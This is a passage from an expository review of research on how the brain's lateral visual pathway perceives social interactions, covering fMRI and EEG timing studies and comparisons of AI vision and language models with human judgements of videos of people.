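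The table gives the results from the back of the pathway to the front. An asterisk marks effects that came from only two of the four participants.

| Region | What it mainly responds to | Feature groups with unique variance | Single features with unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | Edges and other simple features | Motion | None reliable |
| MT | Visual motion | Motion, early network layer\*, emotion | None reliable |
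| Extrastriate body area (EBA) | Bodies | Motion | None |
| Lateral occipital complex (LOC) | Objects | Scene and objects, social primitives, and more weakly motion and emotion\* | Use of objects, facing, distance\* |
| pSTS interaction region | Interactions | Interaction\* | Communication\* |
| STS face region | Faces | Interaction | Communication |
| Anterior STS interaction region | Interactions | Interaction | Communication |

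The overall order fits Pitcher and Ungerleider's proposal. At the front, joint action without communication surprisingly added almost nothing to what communication alone explained.

The result is less clear for the region that Isik had found in 2017. When the researchers showed the original point-light clips to the new participants, the strongest responses lay further forward than before, so they divided the STS into posterior and anterior halves and studied both. The effect of communication was more consistent in the anterior half, and in the posterior half it depended on two of the four participants. Four people are too few to tell whether this reflects real differences between brains or the difficulty of the test. But the natural videos are better evidence for a response to interactions along the STS in general than for one fixed spot at its rear.

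They also complicate the finding on helping and hindering. If the pSTS registered whether an interaction is friendly, ratings of pleasantness might explain some of its activity that other features could not, but they explained none. Pleasantness is a crude measure of helping, though, since a clip may seem pleasant because of the activity it shows rather than how the people treat each other.

The brain's responses to videos of people communicating do not seem to result from larger faces or from viewers looking at faces for longer. McMahon and colleagues measured the faces and found that neither their size nor their position was related to communication. They also tracked the eyes of 11 people, two of whom had taken part in the scans. These viewers spent about 40 per cent of the time looking at faces, but that share depended more on how large the space in the video was than on whether anyone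 was communicating. Lip movements are harder to exclude, but the researchers thought them an unlikely explanation, partly because the responses were mainly on the right of the brain and speech is mostly processed on the left.

In *Visual Neuroscience*, a commentary on the study, Pitcher wrote that the results separate the lateral pathway functionally from the ventral and dorsal ones. The LOC makes that separation less sharp, because it responds selectively to objects yet was the clearest site for distance and facing. McMahon and colleagues suggested that it may represent relations between things in general, including people.

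### Dancing and talking

The weak showing of joint action was odd, because behavioural experiments suggest that people give priority to it. Zhao, McMahon and Isik (2024), in *Separate Neural Representations for Physical and Communicative Social Interactions*, returned to the same scans without choosing features in advance. They arranged the responses as a table *V*, with a row for each voxel and a column for each of 200 videos, and searched for two smaller tables whose product came close to it:

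*V* ≈ *W* × *H*

Each row of *H* is a component, a typical pattern of response across the videos, and *W* gives the weight of each component in each voxel. No entry may be negative, so components cannot cancel each other out. The method is useful because one voxel contains many neurons, which may respond to different things.

Two components were consistent across participants. One followed the ratings of joint action, even after the researchers controlled for motion, and had its largest weights in MT and the EBA. When other volunteers described the videos that produced its strongest responses, their most distinctive word was "dancing". The second followed communication and had its largest weights in the anterior STS, and the most distinctive word in descriptions of its videos was "talking".

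The preprint version of *Separate Neural Representations for Physical and Communicative Social Interactions* reports the same division in a separate set of scans, with 601 clips of a wider range of activities. Joint action appeared further back in the brain than communication, in areas that respond to motion and bodies. The stricter test may have missed it because joint action overlaps with other features of the videos, as McMahon and colleagues had themselves suggested. In *Distinct neural responses for body movement, interpersonal physical interactions, and communicative interactions*, Zhao, McMahon and Isik (2025) have since separated body movement from physical interaction as well, which matters because an activity like dancing involves a lot of movement with or without a partner.

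### Bottom-up or top-down

The spatial order of brain regions does not prove that they process information in that order, and Isik's earlier evidence on timing suggested that processing does not simply run forward. In *The speed of human social interaction perception* (2020), Isik, Mynick, Pantazis and Kanwisher recorded MEG while people looked at photographs of two people who were either interacting or acting independently. A classifier could tell the two apart across different people and scenes, but only from about 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Asking participants to look for interactions did not make the distinction emerge earlier. The difference between two kinds of interaction, mutual gaze and joint attention to an object, emerged at around 500 milliseconds. The first sweep of signals through the visual system ends well before then, so the researchers concluded that the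 brain extracts this information slowly, probably through repeated top-down computation.

Later EEG recordings gave similar times. In *Social-affective features drive human representations of observed actions*, Dima, Tomita and colleagues (2022) found that visual features best explained brain activity from 66 to 138 milliseconds into a video. Features of the action contributed from 162 milliseconds, and social and emotional features made their own contribution only from 446 milliseconds.

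In *An EEG-fMRI Investigation of the Spatiotemporal Hierarchy of Social Actions*, McMahon, Im and colleagues (2024) then showed half-second versions of the 250 videos to 21 people, one of whom they later excluded. The researchers could decode whether a scene was indoors from 96 milliseconds, the distance between the people from about 136, communication from 328 and emotional intensity from 456. They interpreted this order as evidence of a hierarchy.

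The measurements in the two lines of work hardly conflict, since 300 and 328 milliseconds are close for experiments that used different recordings and pictures. The disagreement is about what a late onset means. A hierarchy is an order from simple to abstract information, while "top-down" describes the direction in which signals travel, and a brain could have both. It might register distance and facing in an early forward pass, then need several exchanges between areas to determine whether two people are talking. A photograph contains all its information from the start, so the delay cannot come only from waiting for a video to unfold. As with objects and actions, however, onset times do not show which way the signals traveled, so top-down processing remains an inference. In the NIH plan, Isik expected bottom-up processing to detect an interaction early, and 300 milliseconds is rather late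 for that.

To find out where and when each feature appears, the group used the EEG signal at each moment to predict the fMRI response in each region. In an updated abstract of the same project, McMahon, Im and colleagues (2025) reported that simple social features became available in the pathway before abstract ones. However, social information appeared in the middle and front of the pathway at around the same time, so they concluded that the pathway may not be a strict feedforward hierarchy. In the preprint *A spatiotemporal hierarchy for social interaction perception in the lateral visual stream*, the researchers similarly found that both the simpler and the more abstract features could be decoded in anterior regions at a similar latency. This is hard to reconcile with a sequence in which each region finishes before the next begins, and fits better with regions that work in parallel or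 exchange signals.

Behavioural evidence also suggests more than one stage. In *The Processing Stages for Social Interaction Recognition*, participants saw pictures for 17 to 167 milliseconds. They were about equally good at recognising that people were present and at telling whether those people stood face to face or back to back. They were worse at naming the kind of interaction at every duration.

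Some of the dispute depends on what counts as a social interaction. *The effects of spatial relations and motion information in social scene perception* (2025) distinguishes experiments that show meaningful interactions, with actions, objects and emotions, from those that vary only distance and body orientation. The second kind is based on the view that two bodies facing each other are the most basic interaction the visual system detects. Under that definition, the process could be fast and largely bottom-up. If the term is limited to meaningful exchanges, such as a conversation, the relevant time is closer to 300 milliseconds.

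The same paper describes an fMRI experiment by Landsiedel and colleagues in which the pSTS and EBA distinguished interacting from non-interacting pairs in video clips but not in still frames. The response to photographs in the 2020 MEG study may therefore have come largely from elsewhere. If so, its timing is weak evidence about the region Isik found in 2017.

A 2026 preprint, *Subjective, not objective, socialness drives activity in the brain's third visual pathway*, questions the idea that social perception is largely automatic. It starts from the observation that people disagree about whether moving shapes are behaving socially. Most experimenters nonetheless label each animation in advance, as Isik and her colleagues did with their helping and hindering films. If activity in the pathway follows each viewer's impression more closely than the label, expectations may shape the response through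 top-down signals. Viewers may also differ in what they pick up from the movement itself, which would produce the same result without such signals.

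## Comparing AI models with human viewers

Computer models offer another way to study the dispute over bottom-up and top-down processing. If a model that uses only visible features matches human judgements of interactions, people may not need to reason about minds to make those judgements. Until 2023, the models that best matched human judgements were *inverse planning* models, the top-down kind in Isik's NIH plan. They reason about minds in the sense that they simulate how figures with different goals would move, then select the goals that best fit the observed movement.

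### A graph of agents and relations

In *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, Malik and Isik (2023) built a purely visual alternative called SocialGNN. They thought people relied on relational information, such as the distance and relative motion between two people, so they gave their model a structure that makes these relations explicit.

They tested it on PHASE, a set of 500 animations in which two shapes with eyes move among walls and push objects around. In an online experiment, 308 people rated the relationship between the shapes as friendly, neutral or adversarial, and the researchers took the most common rating as the correct answer. The software that generated the animations gave the shapes neutral goals in 296 of them, but people rated 200 of those as friendly or adversarial. A model that recovered the programmed goals perfectly would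 therefore often disagree with human viewers.

SocialGNN is a *graph neural network*, which represents a scene as a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). It works in five steps:

1. Each agent and each object in a frame becomes a node. The node holds a list of numbers for position, velocity, angle and size, and a label for agent or object.
2. An edge joins two nodes if the things they stand for are touching.
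3. For each edge, the network combines the features of the two nodes, *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ, with the positions of walls and landmarks, *c*: edge = *W* · [*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ, *c*] + *b*. The weights *W* and *b* are the same for every edge, so whatever the network learns from one pair applies to all pairs.
4. A recurrent unit merges the edges of the current frame with what it has retained from earlier frames.
5. After the last frame, a classifier turns the result into "friendly", "neutral" or "adversarial".

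If two agents push a ball without touching each other, the graph links them only indirectly, through one edge from each agent to the ball. When the researchers removed the edges between agents and objects, accuracy fell even though the edges between agents remained.

Malik and Isik mainly compared SocialGNN with VisualRNN, a recurrent network that received the same features in one long list, without the graph. They also tested a version of VisualRNN that also received a list of which things were touching, and an inverse planning model called SIMPLE. When they trained and tested on similar animations, SocialGNN beat all three. Adding the contact list did not improve VisualRNN, which suggests that the graph structure helped, not just the extra information.

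The harder test used 100 animations with new layouts and new goals. Garcia and Isik later listed accuracies of 76 per cent for SocialGNN, 48 per cent for VisualRNN and 83 per cent for SIMPLE, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. People agreed with one another about 83 per cent of the time. SIMPLE generalised best but needed thousands of times as much computing power as either network.

Malik and Isik also compared the full pattern of human ratings with each model's internal representations. On the new animations, SocialGNN and SIMPLE both correlated with the human pattern at 0.51. After controlling for the other model, the correlations were still 0.34 and 0.33, so each model explained part of the human pattern that the other did not. This fits a mixture of perception and inference better than a purely visual account. A later fMRI study, *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain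 neural responses across the social brain*, extended the comparison to the brain and reached a similar conclusion.

SocialGNN's success is less surprising because it learned from human ratings, which SIMPLE did not, and received exact positions and contacts from the simulator. The experiment shows how much a viewer could work out after locating everything in the scene. It did not test that first step, which is a large part of the problem.

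The researchers then tested SocialGNN on 299 YouTube videos of people, using graph edges that followed each person's gaze. SocialGNN again beat the networks without a graph. It also beat VGG19, an object-recognition network whose features predicted whether two people were interacting no better than chance. But it still performed far worse than humans, and it depended on gaze directions that human annotators had marked. In *Relational Information Predicts Human Behavior and Neural Responses to Complex Social Scenes*, Qin, Malik and Isik continued this work by testing two neural networks against both behaviour and brain activity.

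Some social judgements require more than visible relations. In 2024, Haojun Shi, Tianmin Shu, Isik and others introduced MuMA-ToM, a benchmark that tests reasoning about several people at once. It presents household scenes in video and text, with questions about each person's goals and beliefs and about what one person believes another wants. The researchers' own system, which combined a language model with inverse planning, outperformed general multimodal models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

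### The 2025 comparison

SocialGNN was a small model built for one purpose. In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) asked how well existing AI models matched human viewers without being specially designed to do so. They reused the 250 three-second clips from the study of the lateral visual pathway. The clips already had ratings from at least ten people per question, as well as brain scans.

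The researchers tested 348 image models, eight video models and about two dozen language models. Language models cannot process video, so 150 online participants wrote one-sentence captions, at least five for each clip. Image models received seven frames from each clip, and the researchers averaged the results.

Nobody asked the models any questions. The researchers instead recorded the activity inside each model as it processed a clip or caption, compressed each layer's activity to about 4,700 numbers, and looked for a weighted sum of those numbers that predicted the human response. With 200 training clips and thousands of weights, ordinary regression could fit the training data perfectly and learn nothing useful. They therefore used *ridge regression*, which penalises large weights. It finds the weights *b* that minimise

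Σ (*y*ᵢ − *b* · *f*ᵢ)² + *α* Σ *b*ⱼ²,

where *y*ᵢ is the human response to clip *i*, *f*ᵢ is the model's features for that clip, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. For each question they chose the model's best layer using the training clips alone. The final score was the correlation between predicted and actual responses on the other 50 clips.

This is much like neural decoding, with an AI model in place of the brain, and a low score is similarly ambiguous. The model may lack the information, it may hold the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract, or 200 clips may have been too few to find the right weights.

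The table gives scores for the language model with the highest average, the vision model with the highest average (OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images paired with text), and a larger OpenAI language model.

| Human rating | Small language model (MiniLM) | Image model (CLIP) | GPT-3 large embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the space | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Use of objects | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
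| Distance between people | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Facing each other | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Communicating | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Acting jointly | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Pleasantness | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Intensity | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

An image model had the top score for the size of the space, the distance between people and whether they faced each other. A language model had the top score for everything else, although the comparison included far more image models. On average, language models beat both image and video models on joint action and intensity, but their advantage on communication was not statistically significant. Among the image models, size, architecture and training method made no clear difference.

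Small gaps between individual models mean little, because with 50 test clips the sampling error on a correlation of 0.5 is about 0.1. CLIP's score for communication rose from 0.49 to 0.63 when Isik's group repeated the analysis with slightly fewer clips and a different way of choosing the layer.

The language models also relied on captions written by people who had watched the clips and had been instructed to describe "the actions and interactions of the people". Captions for clips of people communicating often contained the word "talking". Garcia and colleagues acknowledged that this may have favoured the language models, and were somewhat surprised that the models did not score even higher.

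The researchers also altered the captions to find out what information the language models used. Removing nouns or verbs usually lowered the scores, but shuffling the words made no significant difference for six of the eight ratings. This is evidence against the paper's suggestion that language models did well because sentences express relations. "The woman hugs the child" and "the child hugs the woman" contain the same words, so a model that does equally well with shuffled captions is probably relying on which words appear, not their order.

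Language models did worst at predicting brain activity, where they had no such help. On average, they did not beat vision models in any region. Video models did better than image models in the middle of the lateral pathway and in the pSTS. In MT, the motion area, the best-ranked video model scored 0.44 and the best-ranked image model 0.25. Further forward, in the anterior STS, the video models' advantage disappeared, and no model scored above about 0.3. The 32 features from the group's 2023 study scored 0.29 there, about as well as networks with millions of parameters.

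### Isik's reading and the main objection

Isik presented the results at a conference in Singapore in April 2025 and discussed them widely in the press. Basu (2025) reported in *AI Falls Short in Interpreting Social Interactions, Study Shows* that she was struck by how badly the models handled moving social cues. In an interview with the American business radio programme Marketplace, she used self-driving cars as an example. To turn left across oncoming traffic, a driver has to work out what other drivers and pedestrians intend to do, and she thought the results showed how much work such systems still needed.

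She also told Marketplace that "AI should be able to get there", since even babies have some of these abilities. But she suspected that more data and bigger networks might not be enough, and that some problems might need "a fundamentally different approach". She advised AI developers to draw on cognitive science and neuroscience, as they had more often in the past.

The experiment supports the general warning better than the specific example, because the clips showed pairs of people in everyday activities and the researchers did not test a driving system. Isik's remark that no model did a great job of telling whether people were facing each other is a little strong, given CLIP's score of 0.78, but it is fair for most of the other models.

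A more serious objection concerns the choice of models. According to Popular Science's *AI still can't beat humans at reading social cues*, most were open models, some were several years old, and none were the newest systems from OpenAI or Anthropic. The OpenAI models tested were mainly CLIP and models that convert text into lists of numbers. The comparison included no commercial assistant that could look at a scene and answer questions about it.

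Such assistants could already do better than the 2025 headlines suggested. *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, also from 2025, tested an OpenAI model that accepts images. The researchers had it rate social features of film scenes directly, and its ratings resembled those of human viewers. Agreement was high for concrete, observable features and lower for abstract ones. The model's ratings and the human ratings also predicted similar patterns of brain activity. The comparison behind those headlines is therefore best understood as a finding about the mostly open models it tested, rather than a limit on what AI can do.

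### Tests of newer models

By 2026 the best models could match people on some social judgements. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models could tell if two people in a 20-second clip already knew each other. This question has a factual answer, unlike a rating of friendliness. All 96 pairs discussed the same type of light question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic did not reveal the answer.

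| Accuracy | Text | Audio | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 49.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote of people | 51.0% | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Best model | 56.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The differences between the best model and the majority vote were not statistically significant. But people improved when they could see the pair as well as hear them, though the best model did not. With video, the model correctly identified 92 per cent of strangers and only 42 per cent of acquaintances, compared with 75 and 70 per cent for the majority vote. The video test included only Google's and Meta's models, so it doesn't show how OpenAI's or Anthropic's would perform.

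Other tests from 2026 also found weaknesses in the use of visual cues:

- *Can Agents Read the Room?* (2026) placed AI agents in simulated social situations. They scored 77 on average when they could succeed mainly through dialogue, but 57 when success depended on cues such as posture or gaze.
- Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi (2026), in *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning*, had people and models predict from a robot's camera whether someone intended to interact with it. People scored about 0.2 higher on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and larger models were not reliably better.
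- Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, identified a specific error that would matter in many social scenes.
- *Eyes on VLM* (2026) found that a model could use visual evidence to detect two people looking at each other, but had more trouble when several people were looking at the same thing.

In November 2026, Ravi, Bargum and colleagues reported in *Social Signal Bench* that small open models trained on examples of signals such as hesitation and scepticism recognised them in video better than general-purpose frontier models did. Seven of the eight authors work at Interhuman AI, the company that produced the benchmark, so they have an interest in showing that specialised training helps. Their human raters disagreed a good deal, especially about interest and scepticism, which makes any single score hard to interpret.

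None of these tests used Isik's clips or her method of mapping features to human responses, so they don't show how the newest models would score in the 2025 comparison. They do suggest that part of the problem persists in models newer than those she tested. Current systems can make good social judgements, but they still get less information than people do from what is visible.

### Adding three-dimensional pose

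In the abstract of her May 2025 award talk for the Vision Sciences Society, Isik described building insights from human vision into new networks. The first large test came that November. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) proposed that people rely on where others are in three-dimensional space and which way they face, and that most vision models do not represent this information clearly.

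Depth matters because a flat picture can make people look closer together than they are. If two people appear to stand side by side, 1 metre apart, but one is 4 metres further back, they are actually √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1 metres apart and much less likely to be together.

Qin and Isik used existing software to estimate the positions of 45 points, including joints and facial landmarks, on the body of each person in the clips from the 2025 comparison. A second program corrected the depth, because the first tended to place babies and children too far away. Averaging the positions over each clip gave 270 numbers for each pair of people. They then reduced these to 12, with three for each person's position and three for the direction of each person's face. They compared these descriptions with 351 image and video models, again using ridge regression.

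The table shows how much the 270 numbers outperformed the average vision model, and how much the vision models improved with the 12 numbers added to their features. All differences are in correlation with human ratings.

| Human rating | Advantage of 270 pose numbers | Models they beat | Average gain from adding 12 numbers | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the space | 0.06 | 93% | 0.06 | 92% |
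| Distance between people | 0.05 | 74% | 0.08 | 87% |
| Facing each other | 0.25 | 99% | 0.29 | 99% |
| Communicating | 0.07 | 76% | 0.15 | 92% |
| Acting jointly | 0.27 | 98% | 0.08 | 66% |

The 12 numbers did almost as well as the 270, scoring only 0.03 lower on average. Removing depth from the 12 lowered the score by an average of 0.29 compared with the full set. Vision models whose features contained more information about three-dimensional pose also tended to match human social ratings better. The correlation was 0.66 for facing and 0.52 for communicating, but zero for the size of the space, so these models were not simply better at everything.

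The improvement from adding pose is the strongest result, because it held for most models and was significant for all five ratings. The direct comparison of pose with the models is weaker, because the pose numbers did significantly better than the average model only on facing, and the test set was down to 47 clips. Qin and Isik had removed 26 of the original 250 clips because the software could not track both people throughout, often when someone was partly hidden. A method based on pose would do worst on those scenes.

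The averaging also discards movement, which Isik's other work treats as central to social perception. Its success suggests that people could have made many of these ratings from a single well-chosen frame. Longer clips, in which people take turns or respond to each other, would better test whether movement adds anything. A feature can predict people's judgements without being one that their brains use, so the evidence does not fully support the paper's conclusion that human perception "depends on" pose.

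### Training on human judgements

The other approach leaves it to the network to discover which features matter. Garcia and Isik showed 245 people three clips at a time and asked which was the odd one out, collecting 49,484 judgements. If someone rejects clip *k*, they have implied that clips *i* and *j* are more alike. The researchers then trained video models to place *i* closer to *j* than to *k*, using the penalty

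loss = max(0, *d*(*i*, *j*) − *d*(*i*, *k*) + 0.2),

where *d* is the distance between two clips in the model's internal representation. With invented distances of 0.5 to *j* and 0.4 to *k*, the loss is 0.3, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Once the distances are 0.3 and 0.6, the loss is zero. A second penalty compared distances across a larger batch of clips with the overall pattern of human judgements. Training changed less than 2 per cent of each model's parameters.

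V-JEPA 2.1, a video model that learns by predicting missing parts of its input, initially explained about 6 per cent of the variance in how similar people found 50 new clips. After the researchers trained it on human similarity judgements, it explained 16 per cent. The best language model, working from captions, explained 13 per cent. People's judgements were noisy enough that even a perfect model could be expected to explain only about 21 per cent. When the researchers instead trained V-JEPA 2.1 to copy the similarities between captions, it explained only 12 per cent, so the version trained on human judgements had learned something from them that the captions did not supply.

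The improvement carried over to the PHASE animations, which contain no faces or bodies. Accuracy on the 100 new animations rose from 55 to 81 per cent, close to the level of agreement among people. Garcia and Isik call this "zero-shot" transfer, although they first trained a simple classifier on the other 400 animations. The network itself had learned only from videos of people, and unlike SocialGNN it worked from the pixels. A test of 100 animations is too small to show that it is more accurate than SocialGNN, which scored 76 per cent.

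All 250 training and test clips came from one collection, and the participants were mostly young people recruited through an American university, so the models may have learned one population's view of a narrow range of scenes. Training made it easier to predict how pleasant and intense an interaction was and who was dominant, but slightly harder to predict whether the people were communicating, the feature most closely tied to activity at the front of the lateral pathway.
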